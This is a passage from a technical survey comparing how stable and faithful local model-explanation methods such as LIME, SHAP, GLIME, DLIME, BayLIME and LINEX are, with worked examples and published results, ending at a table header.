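We can also check the output bound here. The straight part of the model adds the same amount to every slope, so only the ripple matters, and $F$ is 0.1. At $s=0.1$ the bound allows the slope to change by at most 9.7 per unit of distance, and the actual maximum is 5.4. At $s=0.2$ the bound is 2.4, but the actual maximum is 0.013 because averaging has almost removed the ripple.

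Averaging multiplies a ripple's height by $e^{-2\pi^2s^2/\lambda^2}$, where λ is the distance over which the ripple repeats. This factor is one half when $s$ is about a fifth of λ, and less than 1% when $s$ is half of λ. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly describes SmoothGrad as removing high-frequency detail from the explanation, which makes it somewhat less faithful. It attributes the grainy look of ordinary gradient maps to networks' reliance on such detail. If so, smoothing hides ripples that are part of how the model works.

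### The local Lipschitz measure

The usual measure of input stability comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For an explanation $e(x)$, it is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, among all cases within a distance ε:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

A low value means similar cases get similar explanations. For the rippled line at $x=0$ with ε = 0.1, the measure is 28 for the exact gradient and 3.8 for the gradient averaged with $s=0.1$. There is no ideal value, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes are meaningless, they take the maximum over actual records within distance ε.

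Finding the worst neighbour requires a search, and each step of the search needs a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 explanations per case, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost invisible change that lowered the network's probability for the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look very different.

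Across their tests, they concluded that methods based on perturbed samples, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient-based methods. But part of this gap may come from sampling error. If a method gives different results on repeated runs, the numerator does not shrink as the two cases get closer, so the ratio can become very large even when the model is smooth.

### When a gradient is informative

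An explanation that changes quickly may be accurate and still reveal very little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition of an informative explanation. A user who knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, and knows its output at $x$, is left with a set of candidate models. The explanation rules some of them out, and it counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex. The paper uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels on randomly drawn points.

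By this standard, the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. If a candidate fits the random labels, we can alter it in a tiny region around $x$ to give it the required gradient there without changing its value at any labelled point. The candidates with that gradient therefore fit random labels as well as the full set did. The same argument works for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, like the rippled line above. Limiting the size of the gradient does not help either, since the gradient could still change abruptly next to $x$.

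The gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee of local stability. The guarantee consists of a radius $r$ and a rate δ such that, for any two points $y$ and $y'$ within $r$ of the case,

$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(y')\|\le\delta\,\|y-y'\|.$$

The theorem has several conditions:

- The model is differentiable, and there is a known limit on the size of its gradient.
- The data space is closed and bounded, and the data have positive density throughout it.
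- The case lies inside the data space, together with the whole ball of radius $r$ around it.

The user has to receive $r$ and δ along with the gradient, because the gradient's stability adds no information unless the user is told about it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could report both values to make explanations useful for audits and regulation.

The theorem proves that the complexity falls, but not by how much, and it holds even for a tiny radius or a very large δ. Its usefulness therefore depends on the actual values. Within the radius, a prediction from the gradient is wrong by at most $\delta h^2/2$ for a step of length $h$. For the rippled line, δ is 40, so the error is at most 0.002 for a step of 0.01, which is a useful bound. For a step of 0.5, the bound is 5, ten times the length of the step.

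The guarantee is about the model's own gradient, so averaging cannot provide it. A stable averaged gradient shows that the averaged model is smooth, but the original model may still fluctuate over short distances. Günther and colleagues expect many of their negative results to hold also for gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods.

If the model stays within a distance $\eta$ of a straight line, its exact gradient could still differ from the line's slope by any amount, but the averaged slope differs by at most $0.80\,\eta/s$. This limit shrinks as the neighbourhood widens. For the rippled line, it is 0.8 at $s=0.1$ and 0.08 at $s=1$.

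A less local method does not by itself solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of limited depth if the labelled sample is large enough.

### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations without smoothing. Combining other models with a smoothing kernel makes their explanations more robust, but Tan and Tian argue that it may also make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, and their experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network support it.

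They state that the argument holds for any model. This must mean that averaging can reduce faithfulness, not that it always does, because it leaves a linear model's explanation unchanged.

Other work finds that stability can improve faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues note that the most stable explanation is a constant, which is useless, but also cite a proof that smoothing increases faithfulness under some assumptions. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a reason. If an explanation changes much more than the model does between nearby cases, it must predict the model's outputs badly for at least some of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly, but without proof, that robust explanations should generally help to uncover faithful ones.

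Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of faithfulness. Suppose faithfulness means predicting how the output changes when the input moves by a random step $z$ with standard deviation $t$. The expected squared error is

$$E\!\left[(f(x+z)-f(x)-bz)^2\right],$$

and the slope that minimises it is the gradient averaged over a neighbourhood with $s=t$. For the rippled line at $x=0$ and steps with $t=0.1$, the typical error is 0.185 for the exact gradient, 0.115 for $s=0.05$, 0.065 for $s=0.1$ and 0.071 for $s=0.2$. Smoothing makes the explanation more faithful up to $s=0.1$ and less faithful beyond it.

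Ye and Farnia instead measure fidelity as the distance from the unsmoothed gradient. This amounts to measuring fidelity for infinitely small steps, where smoothing can only reduce it. Their result is therefore compatible with the proofs that smoothing helps.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) shows how much the choice of score matters. Its smoothing method slightly lowered the standard faithfulness scores of some explanations but greatly raised their scores on new measures of "robust faithfulness". The paper suggests that the unsmoothed explanations had picked up features that the model uses only in a fragile way. However, the paper introduced both the method and the new measures, so the improvement is weaker evidence than one on the standard scores would have been.

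### Should an explanation change where the model changes?

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) raise a strong objection to treating instability as a defect. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, they argue that an explanation should reflect a model's abrupt changes "and not just what the user expects it to do", and that it is reasonable to demand robust scores only when the model itself is robust.

They also propose a minimum test of faithfulness, in which a positive score should mean that the output rises when the feature increases slightly, and a negative score that it falls. At $x=0.157$ on the rippled line, the output falls when $x$ increases slightly, so the narrow slope of −1 passes the test and the wide slope of 0.73 fails. The wide slope would mislead a developer trying to find out why the model reacts strangely to small changes.

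The objection does not apply to every unstable explanation. LIME can give two applicants with nearly the same income different explanations only because it puts them in different bins. If the model behaves the same way for both, the difference comes from the method. To distinguish such cases from those where the model's behaviour differs, a stability score has to account for how much the model itself changes.

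Even when the change is real, the user may be unable to act on the explanation. Suppose that $x$ is an applicant's income on some scale, $f$ is a credit score, and the applicant is at $x = 0.157$. The narrow explanation correctly shows that a higher income would lower the score, but this holds only for increases of up to about 0.095. If income rises by 0.5, the score rises by 0.55, whereas the narrow slope predicts a fall of 0.5. The explanation does not show where it stops being valid, so an applicant who follows it may turn down a raise that would have helped.

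Measurement error makes the narrow explanation even harder to use. If the recorded income could easily be off by 0.1, the slope at the applicant's true income could be anything from −1 to about 1.8. If the error is normally distributed and all incomes in that region are about equally common, the expected slope at the true income is the gradient averaged with $s$ equal to the standard deviation of the error. The wide explanation is then the best estimate available, even for a user who only cares about tiny changes.

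Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered the same objection and concluded that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. For debugging, they think an explanation should probably include everything that influenced the output, even background noise. For understanding both the model and the phenomenon it predicts, the explanation should concentrate on what the model uses consistently for similar inputs, and may need to be more stable than the model. Ye and Farnia similarly distinguish debugging from scientific discovery, although they study stability between networks trained on different samples of data, not between similar inputs.

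One can also test directly whether an explanation is useful beyond its own case. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) describes a score that measures how well the surrogate fitted at one case predicts the model's output at a neighbouring case. The paper points out that more complex models need smaller neighbourhoods for a linear surrogate to fit, so the neighbourhoods of different cases overlap less.

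In their experiments with neural networks on standard regression data, some widths gave both a reasonable fit and substantial overlap between neighbourhoods. For models like these, a designer can avoid the worst of the trade-off by choosing the width well. For the rippled line, no single width works if the user needs accuracy at both small and large steps. That user needs two slopes, each stated with the range of steps for which it holds.

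## Ways to make repeated runs agree without widening the neighbourhood

When the width σ is small, LIME wastes most of its sample because it draws points from the whole range of the data and then gives nearly all of them no weight. Several methods address this while keeping σ fixed. They differ considerably in how much computation they need, and one of them still widens the neighbourhood.

### Sampling inside the neighbourhood

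The most direct remedy is to draw the points where they will count. Suppose LIME draws samples $z$ from a distribution $P$ and gives each the weight $\pi(z)$. If $\ell(z)$ is the surrogate's squared error at $z$ and $Z$ is the average weight, then

$$E_P[\pi(z)\,\ell(z)]=Z\,E_{\tilde P}[\ell(z)],\qquad \tilde P(z)=\frac{\pi(z)P(z)}{Z}.$$

A program can therefore draw from $\tilde P$, weight every sample equally and minimise the same expected error. It has to divide any ridge penalty by $Z$ to keep the same balance between the penalty and the error.

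Tan and colleagues build GLIME on this identity. For an image cut into segments, LIME keeps each segment with probability one half and switches it off otherwise. One version of GLIME, GLIME-Binomial, instead keeps each segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is 73% at σ = 1 and 98% at σ = 0.5. With 20 segments, σ = 1 and 2,048 samples, the effective sample size is about 43 for LIME and the full 2,048 for GLIME-Binomial. At σ = 5 the two methods draw nearly the same samples, so GLIME-Binomial has almost no benefit.

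GLIME-Gauss adds normally distributed noise to the features themselves. Its slopes are the averaged gradients described in the previous section, so they measure something slightly different from LIME's. Unlike LIME, it doesn't have to fill in missing segments, and LIME's explanations depend on the filling chosen. Tan and colleagues tried five plain colours and the segment's own average as fillings, and the agreement score for the explanations' top segments stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples.

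The test of repeat-run stability used 100 ImageNet photographs, each explained with ten random seeds. It measured agreement with the Jaccard index of the 20 highest-scoring segments, which is the number of segments two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. At the default σ = 0.25, LIME's index was about 0.4 with over 2,000 samples, while both versions of GLIME became stable with 200 to 400. The table gives the index for each method with 1,024 samples. ALIME is an earlier variant that measures closeness with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

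| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME-Binomial | 0.998 | 0.772 | 0.725 | 0.661 |
| GLIME-Gauss | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| ALIME | 0.803 | 0.688 | 0.660 | 0.640 |

There is reason to doubt the 0.998 score. Under the published formula, GLIME-Binomial at σ = 0.25 switches off a given segment about once in nine million samples. For an image with 40 segments, the chance that 1,024 samples include at least one missing segment is about 1 in 200. If the software followed the formula, nearly every run used only the original photograph, and the score measures agreement between explanations that contain no information about which segments matter.

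The other entries are more convincing. At σ = 0.5, each segment is missing from about 18 of the 1,024 samples, which is enough to learn something about its effect, and GLIME-Binomial runs still agree better there than at the wider settings. Agreement between GLIME-Gauss runs hardly depends on the width. Narrowing the neighbourhood does not make repeated runs less stable for either method.

Tan and colleagues prove that, with the ridge penalty, a number of samples growing as $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$ is enough for LIME and one growing as $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is enough for GLIME-Binomial, where $d$ is the number of segments. But the guarantee quoted earlier for LIME without the penalty also grows with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, so much of the gap between the two theorems comes from the penalty. The factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ remains for GLIME-Binomial because no sample can be closer to the photograph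 than one missing segment.

Adherence improved along with stability, and it did so at every width tested, including the small widths where LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero. However, LIME's $R^2$ measures fit on its own weighted samples, so the methods were probably not scored on the same points.

A separate test measured how well GLIME's surrogates fit fresh points within a chosen radius of the photograph. Each surrogate fit best at a radius larger than its σ, as expected in many dimensions, where normally distributed samples lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre. An explanation meant for a given radius therefore needs a σ well below that radius. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, usually gave the best fit, although normal noise sometimes did better at large radii.

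Ten people also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The samples are small, and an explanation can match intuition without being faithful to the model.

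LIME is sometimes more stable on images than in these tests. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained 100 images ten times each and measured how consistently the runs ranked the ten strongest segments, using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). LIME scored 0.889. Two variants that fill in missing segments by inpainting scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic samples did not improve agreement between runs.

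### Samples that approach the case

Samples have to approach the case gradually to get closer than one missing segment. Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME does this by letting features be partly present. For images and time series, it draws a number between $1-\sigma$ and 1 for each segment. A value of 0.9 mixes 90% of the segment with 10% of a baseline, which is a black image or a flat series at zero. For tables, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. Like GLIME, s-LIME fits the surrogate to equally weighted samples.

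If the model is smooth and the surrogate may use every feature, the surrogate's coefficients tend to the model's gradient as σ shrinks to zero. Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME with LIME, setting each to the width that gave it the best average $R^2$. For a neural network on criminal-justice records (the Compas data), s-LIME reached 0.79 and LIME 0.31. For an image classifier on the Cifar10 photographs, s-LIME reached 0.84 and LIME 0.55. Across 14 pairings of a data set with a model that has no jumps, LIME scored higher in only one, by 0.01.

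Each $R^2$ is computed on the method's own neighbourhood, which gives s-LIME an advantage because a line fits a smooth model well if the neighbourhood is small enough. Gaudel and colleagues avoided this problem in a different test, where they explained a logistic regression on the Compas data and knew which features the model used. All the features that s-LIME picked were correct, compared with 52% of LIME's.

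The method cannot explain text classifiers because their input cannot include a word that is 90% present. One could blend the vectors that represent words in a language model, but this would require access to the model's internals. GLIME-Binomial works on text because it only removes whole words, and it was more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews.

For trees and forests, s-LIME gives coefficients of zero once the neighbourhood is too small to contain a jump in the prediction. These zeros are the correct local slope, unlike those produced by LIME's ridge penalty, and more samples will not change them. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger σ or a rule-based explanation. LIME and s-LIME had similar $R^2$ on tree-based models, for instance 0.30 each for a random forest on the Compas data.

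Gaudel and colleagues left the effect on repeat-run stability to future work. The sampling-error formula suggests that it should be good for smooth models.

### Drawing enough samples

Another approach is to keep LIME's sampling method and work out how many samples it needs to choose features. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) do this in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, which is unrelated to Gaudel's s-LIME. The Lasso procedure they use adds features one at a time, each time picking the one most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained. A small sampling error can make it pick the wrong feature.

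At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates, with estimated correlations $\hat c_1>\hat c_2$. It accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $v$ is the variance of a single sample's contribution to the difference, and $z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level (1.64 for 95%). The 2 is there because a new run would have its own sampling error on top of the present one. If the test fails, the program calculates from the shortfall how many samples would pass, draws that many and starts again.

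Ranking two features consistently takes many samples when their effects are similar. In a linear model with slopes of 1, 0.75 and 0.7, Zhou and colleagues found that about 20% of runs with 1,000 samples ranked the third feature above the second, even though the model has no noise. By their formula, a test at the 95% level needs roughly 7,000 samples to separate the two. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so slopes of 0.75 and 0.725 would need about four times as many. If two features matter equally, no number of samples is enough, and the program has to stop at a preset maximum.

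In the main tests, Zhou and colleagues took 50 cases from each of two data sets and explained each case 20 times. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the first $k$ features.

| First k features | Breast cancer: LIME | Breast cancer: S-LIME | Sepsis: LIME | Sepsis: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
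| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The sepsis model reads 25 measurements over 24 hours, so LIME has 600 features to choose from. LIME always used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the breast cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. The results show that larger samples help, but they don't show that the adaptive test works better than a fixed sample of the same size. With the test, users can find out when the sample is large enough without running LIME many times.

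Like LIME, S-LIME needs far more samples when the kernel width is small. In the earlier example with six features and σ = 0.25, LIME would need about 4.7 million samples to reach an effective sample size of 1,000, while a method that samples inside the neighbourhood would need only 1,000. Drawing more samples is sensible at moderate widths but quickly becomes impractical with many features and a narrow neighbourhood.

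### Placing a few samples well

When each query to the model is slow or expensive, the position of the samples matters more than their number. In the sampling-error formula, the error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the inputs, so points close to the case add little information about the slope. Points too far away have no weight. *Green LIME* uses optimal experimental design to find the best compromise, by searching for the set of points that minimises the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix, which measures their joint uncertainty.

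With one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the case. A laboratory experimenter would repeat the measurement at those points, but a model returns the same output for the same input. The method instead draws samples close to each of the two points and adds the case itself.

The test used the toy curve from OptiLIME, with 11 cases, 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs per case. The designed sample lowered the average weighted squared error for ten of the cases, by up to 21% compared with LIME's random sample. It raised the error by 35% for the other case, which was at the edge of the data.

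The paper also reports the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's. With a single feature, this depends only on whether the surrogate slopes the right way, so the averages show how often LIME got the direction wrong. At the narrowest width, 0.01, LIME averaged 0.39 and the designed sample 0.96, which implies that LIME got the direction wrong in about 30 of the 100 runs. For five other cases, all with widths below 0.11, the same calculation gives between 2 and 13 runs. At wider settings, LIME's correlation was as high as the designed sample's. With only ten points spread over the whole range, few or none land in a very narrow neighbourhood.

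The method needs the right width in advance, because the design depends on it. In the test, the widths came from OptiLIME, which runs LIME so many times that it uses far more queries than the design saves. The paper includes the caveat that this would not suit a model that takes a lot of computation to run, and leaves open how to combine the design with feature selection.

When a designed sample consists of two clusters of points, a straight line can always pass through both, so the $R^2$ on that sample will be close to 1 however curved the model is between them. *Green LIME* avoids this problem by measuring the error on a separate grid of 1,001 points. Anyone who uses such a design also needs a separate test sample, which requires extra queries to the model.

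### Removing the randomness

Repeated runs agree perfectly if nothing in them is random. In *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, Zafar and Khan (2021) present DLIME, which replaces LIME's randomly generated cases with records from the training data.

1. It groups the training records by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every record on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.
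2. It stops merging where the next merger would join groups that are much less alike.
3. It finds the training record closest to the explained case and takes all the records in that record's cluster.
4. It fits a linear surrogate to the black-box model's outputs for those records.

Zafar and Khan ran LIME and DLIME ten times on every test case and measured the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the explanations. On breast cancer records, LIME's average distance was 9% for a random forest and 58% for a neural network. On liver patient records, it was 18% and 55%. DLIME's distance was always zero because DLIME is deterministic.

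A fixed random seed would also bring LIME's distance to zero. Zafar and Khan mention this option but object that random samples can look quite unlike real data. That is a fair reason to prefer real records, but it isn't an argument about stability. Agreement between runs normally matters because it shows that sampling error is small. If the method has only one possible sample, the runs agree whether that sample is good or bad, so the score no longer indicates how large the error is.

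DLIME also loses most of the locality, because it in effect widens the neighbourhood to the size of a cluster. The 569 patients in the breast cancer data form just two clusters. DLIME does not weight records by their closeness to the patient being explained, so every patient in a cluster gets the same surrogate, and there are only two sets of coefficients for the whole data set.

Even a cluster may be too small when data are sparse. The hepatitis data have 20 features but only 80 patients with complete records, 64 of them in the training set. If that set were split into two equal clusters, each would have 32 records for estimating 21 coefficients, including the intercept. Zafar and Khan accept that the size of the data set can affect the quality of the explanations. The method also needs access to training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

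The evidence on DLIME's faithfulness is weak. Zafar and Khan compared each explanation with the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same data, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. DLIME scored higher than LIME on the breast cancer data (0.56 against 0.51) but lower on one of the synthetic data sets (0.77 against 1.00) and on heart-monitoring records (0.13 against 0.21). But the logistic regression is a global model, and it is not the model being explained. The comparison therefore favours broad neighbourhoods, which may be why a version of DLIME that used only the 50 nearest records did much worse on four of the six synthetic data sets. *ITL-LIME* (2025), whose method also uses real records, confirms that DLIME's runs agree perfectly but finds that DLIME has lower fidelity than the new method.

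### Adding prior knowledge

If the sample is too small to determine the surrogate's coefficients, information from elsewhere can supplement it. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the surrogate a prior, an estimate of each coefficient made before sampling. The prior can come from explanations of similar cases, a different explanation method, or a tool that checks the model for faults.

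For one feature, let $\mu_0$ be the prior slope and $\hat b$ the slope from the weighted sample alone. BayLIME returns

$$k\,\mu_0+(1-k)\,\hat b,\qquad k=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha A},\qquad A=\sum w\,u^2,$$

where λ is the confidence in the prior and α the confidence in each sample. The prior is the same in every run, so the variation between runs shrinks by the factor $1-k$. In exchange, the average result moves away from the true local slope $b$ by $k(\mu_0-b)$.

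Suppose the true slope is 2, the prior is 1, and 100 samples with a weight of 0.2 each give $A=20$. With λ/α = 20, the variation between runs halves and the average slope is 1.5. With λ/α = 200, the variation falls to 9% of its original size, but the average slope is 1.09, barely above the prior. If the prior is zero and α is 1, the formula reduces to LIME's ridge penalty. LIME's all-zero explanation is thus the special case in which the prior gives every feature zero effect and the sample has too little weight to change that.

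The same thing happens with any prior as σ shrinks under LIME's broad sampling. The weights vanish, $k$ approaches 1, and the explanation becomes the prior. It is then very stable but contains almost nothing about the case. Zhao and colleagues recognise that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but reply that a prior is evidence like any other and that nobody should discard it without good reason.

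The BayLIME paper tested each method on Boston house prices, running it 200 times per case and using Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed. LIME's agreement was very low with fewer than 200 samples. BayLIME's was higher with a prior built from similar houses, and highest with λ/α = 200. Without an informative prior, BayLIME did no better than LIME. The gain matters most when time limits the number of samples, as when a 20-second limit for explaining one image classifier restricted LIME to about 100.

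A prior can also make the explanation more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this on two traffic-sign classifiers with hidden backdoors, where a small patch on the image triggers a wrong answer. They measured how well each explanation's highlighted area overlapped the patch. The prior came from a backdoor detector that was poor at locating the patch, with overlaps of 0 and 0.15. LIME alone scored 0.385 and 0.599, while BayLIME, with the prior, scored 0.406 and 0.637. The improvement is small, but it shows that even a rough prior can help if it points to the right area.

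*ITL-LIME* compares several of these methods on the same data. In one pairing of data and model, the Jaccard index was 0.87 for LIME, 0.99 for Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME and 1.00 for BayLIME. In another, it was 0.97 for BayLIME and 0.95 for S-LIME. S-LIME and BayLIME differ little in agreement, so the choice between them should depend on whether S-LIME's extra queries or BayLIME's extra bias matters more.

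### Why similar cases still get different explanations

For smooth models with continuous inputs, sampling inside the neighbourhood removes the conflict between a small width and agreement across repeated runs. The conflict comes from LIME's broad sampling rather than from locality itself. With on/off features, sampling inside the neighbourhood works only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include a change to one feature. With tree-based models, it works only while the neighbourhood still contains a jump in the prediction.

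None of this makes the explanations of similar cases more alike. A better sample brings each run closer to the slope that unlimited samples would give for that case, and this slope can differ between cases. On the rippled line of the previous section, with $s=0.1$, these slopes differ by 0.54 between $x=0$ and $x=0.157$. Increasing the number of local samples from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of each estimate from about 0.09 to about 0.009, but does not change this difference.

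Better sampling can even make the explanations of two similar cases differ more. LIME's sampling is pulled towards the average case, which happens to smooth its explanations. GLIME-Gauss and s-LIME centre each neighbourhood on its own case, so they lose this smoothing. DLIME gives identical coefficients to all cases in a cluster, but two similar patients on either side of a cluster boundary can get completely different ones, as can applicants in neighbouring bins.

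BayLIME is a partial exception because, when two similar cases share a prior, the prior pulls both explanations towards the same values, even if the model behaves differently in each.

Readers can easily confuse stability under a new random seed with stability under slight noise in the input. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME among the improvements to LIME's sampling and defines stability to include both, but Tan and colleagues' stability tests of GLIME changed only the seed.

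## Ways to make explanations of similar cases agree

Better sampling does not make the explanations of similar cases agree, so a designer has to either measure something other than the model's slope in one small neighbourhood or change the model.

### Averaging SHAP scores over similar cases

SHAP has an advantage over gradients here because it compares outputs instead of slopes and uses the same background for every case. With one feature, the score is the model's output minus the average output for the background, so the scores of two cases differ by exactly as much as their outputs. With several features, if the model's gradient is never longer than $G$, a feature's exact scores for two cases a distance $h$ apart differ by at most $2Gh$. The gradient has no such limit and can reverse over an arbitrarily short distance.

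The shared background also makes SHAP less local. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) describe a model whose output is $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. SHAP gives $x_1$ the same score when it is far above zero as when it is just above zero, where a tiny change would flip the sign of the output. They propose two variants of SHAP, one more local and the other smoother.

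Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to background rows that resemble the explained case. If $z_i$ is a background row and $D_i$ is its distance from the case on the features outside $S$, the average output becomes

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}\,f(x_S,z_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $x_S$ holds the case's own values and $z_{i,\bar S}$ the values from the background row. At a very large σ this is ordinary SHAP, and as σ shrinks to zero, so do all the scores. The scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction for similar cases.

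Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of daily bicycle rentals for a hot day. SHAP gave temperature a positive score, but Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one when the neighbourhood was small. Both scores fit the data, because the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 over all days but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one.

Smoothed SHAP instead computes ordinary SHAP scores for cases near the one being explained and averages them, with more weight on closer cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast the averaged scores can change with the input, and the limit falls as the smoothing width grows.

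With one feature, the two variants split the SHAP score exactly in two. If $\bar f$ is the average output over the background and $\tilde f(x)$ the average over the neighbourhood, then

$$\underbrace{f(x)-\bar f}_{\text{SHAP}}=\underbrace{f(x)-\tilde f(x)}_{\text{Neighbourhood SHAP}}+\underbrace{\tilde f(x)-\bar f}_{\text{Smoothed SHAP}}.$$

The table applies this to the rippled line $x+0.1\sin(20x)$, with a background spread evenly over a wide range centred on 0 and a neighbourhood with standard deviation 0.1.

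| Input | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.079, at a peak of the ripple | 0.179 | 0.086 | 0.092 |
| x = 0.236, at the next trough | 0.136 | −0.086 | 0.222 |

Neighbourhood SHAP gives these two similar cases scores with opposite signs, because one output is above the local average and the other is below it. The straight part of the model does not affect these scores. A score near zero therefore means only that the case is typical of its neighbourhood, and the feature may still have an effect. Smoothed SHAP mostly removes the ripple, and its scores rise steadily with $x$.

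Smoothing can also reverse an individual's explanation. One model assigned only a 9% probability of high income to a 42-year-old who did have a high income. This person's SHAP score was positive for age and negative for education, but both signs flipped once the smoothing width exceeded 1. In the published version of their paper, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that smoothed scores may misrepresent the model, but they consider this acceptable in some uses, such as justifying a decision.

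One suggestion is to set the smoothing width separately for each feature. For example, age is known exactly and needs no smoothing, but body weight needs some because it varies during the day and scales can be wrong.

The two variants also differ in how much computation they need. Changing the width of Neighbourhood SHAP requires no new queries to the model, because only the weights change, but with a small width only a few background rows have much weight, which makes the scores noisier. Smoothed SHAP requires a SHAP explanation for every neighbour.

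### Resistance to manipulation

Besides the two kinds of stability, "robustness" can also mean resistance to a model owner who wants to hide what the model does. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested this on the Compas criminal-justice records, using a known attack. The model predicts reoffending from race alone unless a built-in detector classifies the record as artificial, in which case it uses an irrelevant column.

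SHAP's queries mix one person's values with another's, and many of the mixtures look artificial. SHAP then attributes much of the prediction to the irrelevant column, even though the model's predictions for real people depend on race. Neighbourhood SHAP gives most weight to mixtures of similar people's values, which look more realistic. On four other data sets, detectors were much worse at telling such mixtures from real records when the background was local. On the Compas data, with σ = 0.5, the irrelevant column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race got a larger share of the total score than under Kernel SHAP.

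A narrower neighbourhood can make an explanation harder to manipulate but less stable. Whether an attack works depends on how real the queries look, not on how much the scores vary between runs or between cases. A successful attack can even produce a very stable explanation, which attributes the predictions for all similar defendants to the same irrelevant column in every run, so stability tests would not detect it.

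The protection has limits. If the data are sparse, even the nearest people may differ enough that the mixtures look artificial. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that everyone with appreciable weight has the same race as the defendant, swapping race changes nothing, so race gets a score of zero whether or not there is an attack.

### Keeping only what holds across neighbourhoods

*Locally Invariant Explanations* presents LINEX, a method that fits surrogates to several samples around the case being explained and keeps only what the surrogates have in common.

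1. It fits a linear surrogate to the first sample.
2. It fits a second surrogate to the second sample, but only to the part of the output that the first surrogate leaves unexplained. Every coefficient in either surrogate has to stay between −γ and γ.
3. It refits each surrogate in turn until neither changes, and adds their coefficients to get the explanation.

Suppose fitting two surrogates separately would give slopes of 3 and 1 for a feature, and γ limits each coefficient to between −5 and 5. When they are fitted together, the first coefficient keeps rising to bring the sum of the two up to 3, while the second keeps falling to bring it down to 1. The first stops at its limit of 5 and the second settles at −4, so the sum is 1. If the separate slopes were 3 and −1, the coefficients would stop at 5 and −5, and the sum would be 0.

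The paper proves that, for two samples with independent features, LINEX gives zero if the slopes have opposite signs and the smaller slope otherwise, provided that the limit on the total size of the coefficients is loose enough. With an odd number of samples, LINEX gives the median slope.

In the paper's example, one class lies in a band between two regions of the other. Unlike LIME, LINEX gives similar scores near the edge at both widths tested. It keeps the only relevant feature but gives it a smaller coefficient.

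The table compares LINEX with LIME on iris flowers and a medical survey. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, it compares LINEX with MeLIME, a variant of LIME that draws more realistic samples. The first column of figures gives the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring cases. The second gives infidelity, the surrogate's average error at the explained case, and the third gives the error when the surrogates of neighbouring cases predict that case. Lower values are better in all three columns.

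| Data and method | Difference between neighbours | Infidelity | Error of neighbours' surrogates |
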